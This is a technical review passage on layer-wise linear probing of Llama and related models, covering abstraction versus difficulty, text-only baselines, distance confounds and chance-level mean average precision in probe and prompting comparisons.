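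Little of this carries over directly to Llama. Only four of the 25 models are decoder-only transformers, and the largest of these, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half as many parameters as the smallest Llama 3.2 model. Batra and colleagues tested these four only on multiple-choice questions, so none of the average-pooling results come from them. The four models' median peak was at a relative depth of 0.54, with half of the peaks between 0.33 and 0.69. This is weak evidence that probes work best in the middle layers, because a difference of a percentage point or less can determine where the peak falls. In 77.1% of these profiles, some layer in the first third was within one percentage point of the best.

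The study also proposes a way to choose a layer without labels. The method scores the geometry of each layer's states and slightly favors layers about 80% of the way up. In the main test, which covers 383 profiles, all from encoders, the chosen layer beat the last layer by an average of 1.20 percentage points, while the best possible choice would have gained 3.00. On the four small decoders, the gain was 0.11 points out of a possible 1.60. A separate check on a larger decoder, Qwen3.5-4B, found a gain of 0.89 points, based on six profiles.

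## Probing experiments on Llama and similar models

Since 2024, several studies have trained probes on every layer of Llama and similar models. Many report that probes detect simple properties best in early layers and complex ones best in later layers. Bogdan tested this idea most directly, using similarly constructed short texts involving one, two or four objects. His results fit a steady increase in abstraction across layers fairly well for a small model, but not for a large one.

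### From one object to four

Bogdan's small model was the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B. For the experiment on single objects, he took 300 objects and 20 common features, such as "is edible", from a study in which people listed the features of everyday things. He gave the model two-word texts such as "An apple" and trained a probe for each feature at each layer. Each probe was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. He tested each probe on objects left out of its training data.

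Accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7, then fell, and rose again in the last few layers. Bogdan thinks the late rise reflects the model preparing to predict the next word. The decline before it could mean that the middle layers represent something more abstract, or, more simply, the features of an apple may be harder to read there because the word "apple" is harder to identify. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes have the most trouble identifying the input token in roughly the middle half of a network.

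Bogdan ran three tests on relations between two items. The first used 342 pairs of an object and a scene, such as a tractor and a farm, which people had rated for how likely they would be to find the object in the scene. He predicted the average rating with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, and the predictions were best at layer 11. The second used 60 word pairs that people had rated for relatedness, such as "church" and "organ", and performance peaked at a similar depth. The third involved predicting whether an animal would eat a food, and performance peaked at layer 10.

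The food test has the best controls. A deer eats leaves but not meat, and a lion eats meat but not leaves, so neither the animal nor the food predicts the answer alone. This is the XOR pattern again, and a linear probe fails on it unless the model has already combined the animal and the food. Bogdan also trained the probe on plant-eaters and tested it on meat-eaters, then did the reverse. A probe that had learned "leaf means yes" from the deer would answer wrongly for the lion. He first normalised the states by food so that the food alone would not skew the probe's answers.

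A probe could more easily pass the relatedness test by recognising word pairs from its training data. Bogdan used each pair in both orders, and he doesn't describe keeping both orders in the same set when he divided the data. "Church and organ" could therefore have been in the training set and "organ and church" in the test set.

For analogies, Bogdan used chatbots to write 50 examples and made two kinds of invalid version:

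| Version | Text | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | |
| Easy invalid | "Like a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree" | Either half alone |
| Hard invalid | "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg" | Only a comparison of the two halves |

He also reordered each valid analogy in three ways that keep it valid. If the four nouns are A, B, C and D, the valid orders are AB:CD, BA:DC, CD:AB and DC:BA. Swapping the last two nouns in each gives the invalid orders AB:DC, BA:CD, CD:BA and DC:AB. Every ordered pair appears once as the first half and once as the second half in each group. If Bogdan made a hard invalid version of every valid analogy, a probe that detected only the words, or only one half of the sentence, would score 50%. Scoring higher would require the model to have related the two halves.

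Probe accuracy for analogies peaked in layers 10 to 15, compared with layers 8 to 12 for two-item relations. The ranges overlap, and Bogdan calls the difference subtle. Results from the easy analogies make it harder to interpret. Accuracy peaked around layer 10 at the second noun, where the probe could only be judging a two-item relation, and slightly later at the fourth noun, even though the last two nouns were enough to give the answer. The model may have been representing the whole analogy by then, or a later position in the sentence may be enough to move the peak.

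The filler experiment makes the second explanation more plausible. With about 100 words of filler between the target sentence and the word that Bogdan probed, the signal moved to deeper layers for single objects, relations and analogies. In the short texts, more items also mean more text for the model to draw on. Part of the reason the signal peaks later for four items than for one is therefore probably that the model needs more layers to gather the information.

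Bogdan also tested grammar, but judged the results inconclusive. Past, present and future tense were easiest to tell apart in layers 3 to 5, and ungrammatical phrases such as "I are" were easiest to detect in layers 3 and 4. But accuracy at distinguishing simple from perfect tenses rose until layer 14 and then stayed high. These results offer limited support for the idea that syntax comes first.

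### Two peaks in a larger model

Bogdan repeated several of the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer model tuned to follow instructions. It reached similar accuracy on the easier tasks and did better on food, hard analogies and text followed by filler. However, the profiles for relations and analogies now had two peaks, in layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33. He also found the double peak in Qwen 2.5 72B, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units.

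If a peak marks the layers that work at a certain level of abstraction, the large model moves past relations to more abstract information, returns to relations, and then becomes more abstract again. Bogdan offers two other explanations. The model may have two hierarchies, one that handles a phrase and another that builds up information about the whole text. Or it may use the wider context to revise the phrase-level information it produced earlier. He presents both ideas as speculation, but the dip coincides with a rise in information about sentences that came before the filler, which supports some link to context.

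Comparing the models by relative depth suggests that the earlier of the two peaks is the unusual one:

| Property | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B, earlier peak | Llama 3.3 70B, later peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-item relations | 0.29–0.43 | 0.15–0.20 | 0.31–0.41 |
| Four-item analogies | 0.36–0.54 | 0.15–0.20 | 0.31–0.41 |

For two-item relations, the large model's later peak is almost exactly where the small model has its only peak. The large model also shows no gap between the layers where relations and analogies peak, at least at the precision of these ranges. This is stronger evidence than the dip against the idea that abstraction rises steadily through the layers, because that idea predicts that analogies peak later than relations.

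The dip was clearest in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, not in the residual stream, so it doesn't mean the model lost information about the relation and later recovered it.

Bogdan also found that accuracy for the 70B model's attention outputs zigzagged from one layer to the next between about layer 40 and layer 70. He measured this by correlating the change in accuracy at each layer with the change at the next layer, which gave an average correlation of −0.33. He interprets the pattern as coordination between neighbouring layers.

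A negative correlation of this kind can arise from noise alone. Suppose the true accuracy is constant and each layer's measured accuracy has an independent error $e_\ell$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The change at layer $\ell$ is $d_\ell = e_\ell - e_{\ell-1}$, and

$$\mathrm{corr}(d_\ell, d_{\ell+1}) = \frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

Noise would also leave changes two or more layers apart uncorrelated, and Bogdan found almost no correlation between them. His better evidence against noise is that the rises and falls tended to occur at the same layers in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31 in the large model and only 0.06 in the small one. Independent errors wouldn't produce that pattern. Some attention blocks probably do add more of this information than their neighbours, but this could happen without coordination between layers.

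Other evidence also counts against a single rise in abstraction from early to late layers. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a small number of active features, and found that features from early layers reappeared in later ones. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) used seven tasks, including parts of speech and sentence position, to try to locate the boundaries between processing stages. In Llama 3 70B, the 95% confidence intervals for the boundaries were 59 to 60 layers wide, about three-quarters of the network. The paper interprets this as a very gradual transition, but it could equally mean that the data are insufficient to locate the boundaries or to establish that any exist.

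### Abstraction or difficulty?

The best-known claim that complex ideas need deeper layers comes from Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*. They trained linear probes on nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their nine datasets covered facts, emotion and reasoning, all with yes-or-no labels. They trained the probes on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest, using as input the states from the normalisation step between each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks.

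Jin and colleagues ranked their tasks by how accurately Llama 3 8B Instruct answered all the questions, though they describe the tasks as differing in abstraction. Coinflip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, was the hardest, with 50.8% accuracy. IMDb film reviews were the easiest, with 93.7%. A task can be difficult because it involves an abstract relation, but also because the facts are obscure or the question is badly worded.

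There is also a circularity. Jin and colleagues call a task easy if probes classify it well in early or middle layers, and complex if they succeed only in deeper layers or not at all. With that definition, complex tasks need deeper layers whatever the model does. The ranking by Llama 3's own answers is independent of this, but it doesn't predict the peaks well. These are the accuracies for Llama 2 7B on six of the nine tasks:

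| Task | Llama 3 8B's own answers | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinflip | 50.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 91.5% | 81.5% |
| Counterfact (facts) | 52.8% | 49.3% | 68.4% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| CommonClaim (common knowledge) | 56.1% | 74.0% | 73.6% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Cities (locations) | 76.9% | 48.7% | 93.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| STSA (film reviews) | 90.3% | 67.8% | 51.3% | 84.7% | 93.5% |
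| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.7% | 73.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 94.4% |

Accuracy peaks at the last layer for the two easiest tasks and halfway up for the two hardest, so there is no sign here that harder tasks peak later. IMDb's exact peak means little, because its accuracy barely improves after the midpoint. The tasks do differ in how high accuracy gets and how early it becomes good. Cities and Counterfact both test whether a simple factual statement is true, yet by a quarter of the depth accuracy reaches 93% on Cities and only 68% on Counterfact. The gap seems to depend more on the facts than on how abstract the question is.

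How a study measures depth can also create an effect of difficulty. Jin and colleagues use 70% accuracy as the sign that a model has effectively understood a task. Suppose accuracy follows

$$p(x) = 0.5 + h\,f(x)$$

where $x$ is relative depth, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, and $h$ is the most that accuracy can gain over guessing. It reaches 70% when $f(x) = 0.2/h$. A task that tops out at 100% gets there 40% of the way through its rise, while one that tops out at 75% has to wait until 80%. The harder task appears to need deeper layers even if the two profiles have exactly the same shape.

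Their claim that models already understand CommonClaim in shallow layers has a different problem. Accuracy is 74.0% at the first layer of Llama 2 7B, but the F1 score is only 0.031. F1 combines the share of positive cases a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, so the probe was giving the more common answer almost every time. By the middle layer, F1 had risen to 0.477 but accuracy had risen by only 1.3 points, so accuracy hides most of the change. For STSA, the low accuracy at a quarter of the depth is also misleading. The AUROC there was 0.913, so the probe ranked the reviews well but put its cutoff in the wrong place.

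Diera and Scherp (2026) ran a better test of abstraction in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, holding the format fixed and changing only the relation between two words. They sampled 1,000 word pairs from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, for each of five classes: synonyms, antonyms, a word followed by a more general one (dog and animal), a word followed by a more specific one (dog and beagle), and unrelated words. They put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", and kept the words in the test set out of the training set. Their probes predicted a pair's class from the average state over all tokens in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

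| Relation, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy over layers | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 91% | 98% |
| More specific word | 80% | 84% |
| More general word | 66% | 75% |
| Synonym | 72% | 74% |
| Unrelated | 86% | 93% |

The relations differed a lot in difficulty, but their peak layers followed no consistent order across relations or models, and the confidence intervals for the peaks were wide. The centre of gravity was near the middle for every relation and model, as it would be for a flat profile. If harder relations peaked deeper, synonyms should have peaked well after antonyms, but they did not do so consistently. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that concepts emerge gradually over a range of neighbouring layers, so the single best layer shows only part of the process. Diera and Scherp's broad profiles are consistent with this.

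They also probed the separate parts of each layer. The full residual stream was usually the most informative. In Llama, the feed-forward output did somewhat better than the attention output, while in the smaller models the two did mostly equally well. This doesn't show that feed-forward blocks compute the relations, because their input already includes what attention added.

To test whether the probes detected the direction of a relation, Diera and Scherp swapped the words and the expected label. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for more general words and from 89% to 65% for more specific words. So the probes partly relied on something else. They may have used how general each word is by itself, since "animal" is likely to be the broader term and "beagle" the narrower one whatever they are paired with. They may also have used part of speech, as WordNet doesn't list broader and narrower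 terms for adjectives. We can't tell how much these clues contribute without a classifier trained on the words alone.

New wording also changed how accuracy varied across layers. When the probes were tested on Llama with an unfamiliar sentence, accuracy averaged over layers and relations fell from 72% to 47%, but accuracy at the best layer rose from 84% to 92%. With just the two words and no sentence, the average was 55% and the best layer reached 74%. Probes at many layers had evidently learned something about the training sentences. Tests with familiar wording can therefore show high accuracy across many layers even if only a few layers support a probe that works on new text.

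In the 2026 workshop paper *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens compared kinds of task instead, using 215 prompts in 16 categories and training 128 probes on the layers of four instruction-tuned models. Logical reasoning and spatial navigation could be decoded at earlier layers than some other categories. This fits poorly with the view that abstract content comes late, although a probe may only need to recognise that a prompt looks like a logic puzzle, which is much easier than solving one.

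The study also shows that such rankings depend heavily on how the states are scaled. By default, Bouwens rescaled every coordinate to the same mean and spread. The resulting ranking correlated only 0.287 with the ranking from raw states, and 0.101 with the ranking from states scaled to the same length. With about 13 prompts per category, he recommends comparing only early, middle and late layers. Even some of those comparisons may be unreliable.

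These results don't support difficulty as a general explanation for later peaks, and they support abstraction only weakly. Bogdan's hard analogies are good evidence that Llama combines four items by the middle layers. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) fits with this, reporting that analogies between stories become easier to separate linearly in middle layers. But the order of Bogdan's peaks could depend largely on how much text the model has to combine.

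### What the words alone give away

None of these comparisons includes a text-only baseline, a classifier given the words but not the model's hidden states. Such a baseline can change how we interpret a high probe score. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They wanted low-compute monitors that could show which concepts a model was representing as it processed text.

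The researchers took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each, one with the concept and one without. For ambition, one pair contrasts "I aim to reach a million followers this year" with "I need the followers to see this". They removed pairs that named the concept directly with words such as "ambitious" or "aspire". They then had an LLM classifier check the labels and kept only the pairs whose two versions it labeled oppositely. This left 11,854 examples for ambition.

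Abdelwahab and colleagues used probes on Llama 3 8B to detect whether a sentence was about ambition. When they averaged the embeddings of all the tokens, the probe was already 87% accurate at layer 0, before the model had done any processing. A probe on the last token alone was close to 50% accurate at layer 0, 81% after one layer, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. Without the averaged result, these last-token figures would suggest that the information about ambition emerges gradually as the model processes the sentence.

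A linear probe on averaged embeddings can't use word order or context. For a text of $N$ tokens with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_N$, its score is

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot e_i) + b$$

It gives every token a fixed score and averages the scores, so words such as "aim" and "reach" count towards ambition wherever they appear. This method reaches 87%, so most of the rise in the last-token profile could come from attention carrying information about those words to the last token. The remaining four or five points might reflect a richer representation of the sentence's meaning, or only better use of the same words.

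Abdelwahab and colleagues ran controls in which they randomised the training labels or the input tokens. Accuracy fell to about 50%, and they concluded that the probes themselves weren't learning the concepts. But a classifier that only counted words would also fail these tests. Even with the controls, the results could mean that the model represents ambition, or only that ambitious sentences in the dataset use different vocabulary.

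Their test on longer stories is more informative. They generated 50 stories for each concept, each 32 sentences long, with the concept appearing only in the two sentences that linked the paragraphs. For ambition, the last-token probe's average output at layer 13 rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell again afterwards. A running average over all the tokens so far did not show this pattern, which they take as evidence that the model does more than average words. But the comparison is unfair to averaging, because the first linking sentence follows ten unrelated ones and its words make up only about a tenth of the average. Averaging the embeddings of the current sentence alone would have been a stronger baseline.

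They acknowledge that subtle patterns in the generated text may reveal the labels. The training and test examples came from the same generator and prompts, so any such pattern would help the probe on both.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's hidden states, before it starts to answer, reveal what a user's request requires. Each request has three yes-or-no labels, which together give eight classes: whether it needs outside information, whether the information must be processed (by calculation, for instance), and whether the request changes something in the world, such as making a booking.

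They trained on 1,600 requests, half from existing benchmarks and half newly generated. For the generated half, they wrote eight requests for each scenario, one per class, so that the probes couldn't infer the class from the topic. They kept all eight in the same data split. The 920 test requests included 400 from subject areas absent from the generated training data and 200 from benchmarks not used in training. They selected the best layer for each label on a separate validation set, then ran the probes on the last token of the prompt.

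They also trained three classifiers without access to the probed model's states. One counted words and word pairs, another added short strings of characters, and the third used E5, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. The table gives the share of requests for which all three labels were correct in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
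| Words and characters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Hidden-state probes | 94.0% | 60.5% |

On the main test, the words alone were enough to reach 83 to 86% accuracy, and the probes scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher. Most of the probes' accuracy therefore doesn't require anything the model computed.

For the second test, GPT-5 wrote requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them without seeing the intended labels. In one request, the user says that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. "Current" and "stock" suggest a live inventory search, but the answer is in the request itself. On 220 such requests, the probes scored about 22 points higher than the best baseline. Results were similar for Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

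This supports a stronger conclusion than the ambition result because the clues in the wording now point to the wrong label. In the ambition data they point to the correct one, so a probe based on the sentence's meaning and one based on word counts make nearly the same predictions. When the clues mislead, the word-count probe should become less accurate, and a probe that does better must be using other information. The separate baselines also show how much accuracy word counting loses. The probes' own accuracy fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, so they still relied on some surface clues.

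The three labels also weren't equally abstract. The label for whether a request changes the world depended on the request's explicit verbs, so "find a hotel" counted as only looking, even if the user meant to book one. On requests that were misleading about the label being probed, the probes were 97.3% accurate for this label, whose definition was closest to the words, compared with 72.7% for outside information and 67.1% for processing.

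The best layers in Llama were 14 for outside information, 7 for processing and 16 for changes to the world. These numbers are weak evidence for a hierarchy, because the validation set had only 160 requests and each one changed accuracy by 0.625 percentage points. For outside information, the probe at layer 14 classified 159 requests correctly and the probe at layer 16 classified 158. For changes to the world, layers 16, 19 and 22 tied at 159, and layer 16 was chosen because it gave the best combined score with the other labels. In Qwen 3 8B, the chosen layer for outside information was the last of 36.

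Choo and colleagues also showed the models four examples and asked them to classify the requests in words. Llama got all three labels right 68.0% of the time, 26 points below its probes. The probes learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, so this gap doesn't mean that Llama encodes the right labels but fails to output them. The study didn't test whether the models use the information the probes detected to choose tools. The layer where a probe is most accurate may also not be the best one to intervene on. In Pythia-160M, *Refit the Probe* found the highest probe accuracy at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

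Another kind of baseline uses a weaker model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes on a 70B model's states to predict which prompts would trigger an unusual mode of response. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, peaked at 0.87. The same type of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, which had never produced those responses, reached 0.72 because the prompts differed in ambiguity. If the shortcut depends on context, this baseline is harder to beat than word counts, since even a small model can detect ambiguity. The remaining gap may still partly reflect the larger model's more detailed representation of the prompt.

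A text-only baseline has the same score at every layer, so it can't explain why one layer does better than another. Researchers would need to plot accuracy on misleading examples across all layers to find where a model uses more than the wording. Choo and colleagues tested those examples only at the layers they had already selected.

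## Detecting parallel stories and parallel phrases in Llama 3

Choo and colleagues compared their probes with classifiers that saw only the words of a request. In their 2026 study of Llama 3, McGovern and colleagues used an even simpler baseline, based only on how far apart two phrases are, and it outscored all their probes. The researchers studied abstract similarity between stories with the same moral and between phrases with the same form. They also asked the models to judge these similarities in words, and concluded that Llama encodes more information about parallel phrases than its answers show. The distance baseline weakens that conclusion, and so does the score a random ranking would get.

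### The stories and the sermons

The stories come from *ARN* (2023), by Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues. *ARN* draws on 2,500 short stories that crowdworkers wrote to illustrate 250 proverbs, and treats two stories as analogous if they share a proverb. In one example, a new chief executive rushes into a bid for a startup that ends up costing his company a fortune. In the matching story, someone puts too much oil in the fryer and burns the turkey. Both illustrate "hindsight is always twenty-twenty". In the distractor, another new chief executive wants to change the chip in a laptop and learns that the whole machine needs a new design.

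Sourati and colleagues deliberately made many of the matches hard. For each "far" analogy, they chose the story with the same proverb whose sentence embedding (a single vector from a model trained to compare sentences) was least similar to the query's. "Near" analogies, which GPT-3.5 drafted and the researchers edited, also share things like characters and settings. Guessing between a far analogy and a distractor that resembled the query on the surface would be right 50% of the time. Picking the story with the more similar embedding was right only 1% of the time. GPT-4 was right 29% of the time and people 91%.

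The parallel phrases come from *Introducing Rhetorical Parallelism Detection* (Bothwell, DeBenedetto and colleagues, 2023), for which an expert marked them in 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo. One set is "satiety might thirst", "strength might be weakened", "health might be wounded", "life might die", in which each phrase pairs a noun with a verb that contradicts it. On average, a set contains 2.26 phrases and a phrase contains about four tokens. Parallel phrases often have few words in common, and 24% of pairs share none. The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. When two annotators marked the same text, their agreement on exact sets gave an F1 score of only 0.41.

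### Turning hidden states into a ranking

McGovern and colleagues turned both tasks into rankings. Each example has an anchor story or phrase and a pool of candidates, and a good scorer ranks the candidates that are parallel to the anchor, called positives, highest. For stories, the positives share the anchor's proverb. The researchers first removed stories that a grammar model classified as badly formed, which left 872 of 1,315. For phrases, the positives are the other members of the anchor's set, and the negatives come from elsewhere in the same sermon, which limits how well topic alone can separate them from the positives.

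Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters processed each story or sermon whole, and the hidden states for each phrase were then extracted and pooled. The detailed results are for the 1B model, which has 16 layers. Processing the whole sermon saves computation and preserves context, but if the anchor phrase comes before the candidate, the candidate's hidden states can already contain information about the anchor.

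The simplest scorer is the cosine similarity between the anchor's vector $h_a$ and the candidate's vector $h_c$, which needs no training. The two learned scorers, one linear and one a small neural network, receive

$$\phi(a,c) = \big[\,h_a;\; h_c;\; |h_a-h_c|;\; h_a\odot h_c\,\big]$$

where the last two parts are the absolute difference and the product, coordinate by coordinate. For the 1B model, this comes to 8,192 numbers. Training minimises

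$$J = -\log \sigma\big(s(a,p) - s(a,n)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $s$ is the score, $p$ is a positive and $n$ a negative. The loss falls as positives score higher than negatives for the same anchor.

In the linear scorer, the $h_a$ part adds the same amount to every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. The $h_c$ part scores each candidate without using the anchor. If positives differ from negatives in some general way, such as style or how cleanly the phrase begins and ends, the scorer can do better than chance without comparing candidates to the anchor.

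For phrases, McGovern and colleagues also trained a scorer on only the number of tokens between anchor and candidate, with and without its sign. They trained another scorer on this distance together with the hidden-state features.

### Mean average precision and its chance level

The main measure is mean average precision (MAP). For each positive in an anchor's ranking, we calculate the share of positives among the candidates up to and including that one. The anchor's average precision is the average of these shares. If two of five candidates are positives and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. MAP is the average over all anchors, and it equals 1 when every positive ranks above every negative.

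A random ranking can get a surprisingly high mean average precision (MAP). *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) lists all ten ways of placing two positives among five candidates. The mean of their average precision scores is 0.593, although only 40% of the candidates are positives.

The general formula follows from a short argument. Suppose there are $R$ positives among $N$ candidates, and one particular positive lands at rank $i$. The $i-1$ candidates above it include $(i-1)\frac{R-1}{N-1}$ of the other positives on average, so the expected share of positives at that point is

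$$\frac{1}{i}\left(1 + (i-1)\,\frac{R-1}{N-1}\right)$$

In a random ranking, every rank from 1 to $N$ is equally likely. Averaging over them gives

$$\text{chance MAP} = \frac{H}{N} + \left(1-\frac{H}{N}\right)\frac{R-1}{N-1}, \qquad H = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$$

This agrees with the theorem that Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove for rankings cut off at any length. For 20 candidates, chance depends heavily on the number of positives:

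| Positives among 20 candidates | Chance MAP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.40 |

A MAP of 0.35 could therefore show some skill or none, depending on the pool.

### The scores

These are the results for the base version of Llama 3.2 1B. The instruction-tuned version did about as well.

| Scorer | MAP, stories | MAP, phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.324 | 0.889 |
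| Linear | 0.347 | 0.915 |
| Small neural network | 0.351 | 0.928 |
| Distance alone | | 0.9843 |
| Hidden states and distance | | 0.9845 |

Scores also vary more across layers for phrases than for stories. For stories, every layer scores between 0.33 and 0.35, about the same as a learned blend of all the layers. For phrases, MAP is 0.73 to 0.75 in layers 0 to 2, peaks at 0.93 to 0.94 around layers 8 and 9, and stays above 0.90 up to the last layer. On their own, the phrase scores look like good evidence that a small Llama extracts rhetorical structure by its middle layers.

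### What the distance baseline changes

The distance scorer ranks phrases almost perfectly without using the Latin text, because parallel phrases are close together by definition. Bothwell and colleagues require this because a listener has to remember the first phrase when hearing the second. In their data on Augustine's sermons, the average gap is 2.54 tokens. A sermon averages about 1,690 tokens, and two random points in a text of that length are about 560 tokens apart on average. When negatives come from all over the sermon, the nearest candidate is therefore almost always the right one.

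A probe can therefore score highly on this task using only vectors that reveal which phrases are close together, without any information about rhetorical structure. McGovern and colleagues make much the same point, describing the signal as structural rather than semantic. But the baseline doesn't prove that the probes rely on distance. Adding hidden states to distance raised MAP by only 0.0002, but distance alone left at most 0.016 to gain. This test could therefore hardly detect information about rhetoric in the hidden states, even if they contained a good deal of it.

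Hidden states can reveal closeness in several ways. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the state of token $t$ in text $d$ into averages:

$$h_{d,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_d + \mathrm{resid}_{d,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all states, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is what tokens at position $t$ have in common across texts, $\mathrm{ctx}_d$ is what tokens in one text have in common, and the last term is the remainder. The positional part changes smoothly along a text, so it is nearly the same for neighbouring tokens. It is small in Llama 2, where its size relative to the centred states averaged 0.07 to 0.21, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2. A trained scorer can still give extra weight to the coordinates that carry it.

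Attention can also make the hidden states of neighbouring tokens similar without any learning. Token 51 can draw on only one more token than token 50, so the two receive nearly the same mixture. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) tested how often a token's hidden state was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens. In untrained six-layer networks, it was about half the time for the embeddings and 97% to 99% of the time after one layer. These networks were tiny and lacked the position encodings that Llama uses, so the size of the effect in Llama could be quite different.

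Hidden states may also contain information about neighbouring words. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify tokens up to three positions earlier. This information faded quickly at the last token of names and multi-token words, but not at other tokens. Since the gap between parallel phrases averages 2.54 tokens, the hidden states at the start of the second phrase may often contain information about the end of the first.

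Closeness might also explain why the scores rise with depth. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that only the first few tokens have distinct position vectors after one layer, while tokens at all positions have them several layers later. This would fit the rise from 0.73 to 0.93. The networks that Zuo and colleagues trained fit this explanation less well, because the similarity between neighbours was strongest in layers 2 and 3 and then weakened.

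The early layers probably also benefit from repeated words, since three-quarters of parallel pairs share at least one. Even phrases with no word in common may share tokens, because Llama's tokeniser splits many Latin words and the verbs often have the same endings. McGovern and colleagues compared parallel and non-parallel phrases by word overlap, parts of speech and sentence embeddings. Non-parallel pairs scored lower on nearly every measure, including the purely lexical ones. However, they report distributions of scores rather than MAP, so we can't compare these measures directly with the probes.

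There is still good reason to expect Llama to represent parallelism, because it is trained to predict what comes next, and the pattern helps with that after text such as "satiety might thirst, strength might". The phrase results are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if the probes only detected which phrases were next to each other.

### Does Llama know more than it says?

For the comparison with prompting, McGovern and colleagues gave each model an anchor and 20 candidates in random order. They asked it to score every candidate from 0 to 10 and give reasons for the top three. For phrases, they also supplied 50 tokens of context and used only the first phrase of each set as an anchor, so that the context would not contain the answer.

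Besides MAP, they measured pairwise accuracy, which amounts to an AUROC within each candidate pool, so guessing gives 0.5 however many positives there are.

| Prompted model | Phrases, MAP | Phrases, pairwise | Stories, MAP | Stories, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B Instruct | 0.178 | 0.466 | 0.349 | 0.494 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.171 | 0.476 | 0.348 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.818 | 0.892 |
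| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.908 | 0.956 | 0.816 | 0.889 |

For phrases, the 1B model scores 0.93 when probed and 0.18 when prompted. The prompted score is at chance level for one positive in 20. Some anchors have more than one positive, which raises chance to about 0.19 using the average set size in Bothwell and colleagues, or 0.21 using the slightly larger average that McGovern and colleagues give. Pairwise accuracy is also close to 0.5, so the models' rankings were essentially unrelated to the right answer. McGovern and colleagues describe a fivefold gap between what the model encodes and what it can use, but that figure compares a good probing score with guessing.

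A random ranking may mean that Llama doesn't recognise the parallels, but it may also mean that Llama can't score 20 Latin phrases in the required format or gives nearly all of them the same score. The prompts can't show which of these is the cause.

The two tests also used different candidate pools, and the probes had information that the prompts lacked. The probes used vectors from the complete sermon in its original order, whereas shuffling the candidates removed the spatial cues from the prompts. The probes also had labelled training examples, while the prompts had only instructions. This extra information may explain most of the gap between 0.93 and 0.18.

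Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how much such a gap can shrink with a fairer comparison. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe still told valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument left out of its training data. Most of this information had reached the output, where the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe. The "yes" score was always higher, but moving the cutoff for the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

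The same correction wouldn't help with a ranking, because adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged. But if Llama wrote 8 for nearly every candidate, the probabilities it gave to 7, 8 and 9 might still differ between candidates. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities, could recover a ranking that the written answers don't show. If this ranking were also random, that would strengthen the case that Llama has knowledge it can't express.

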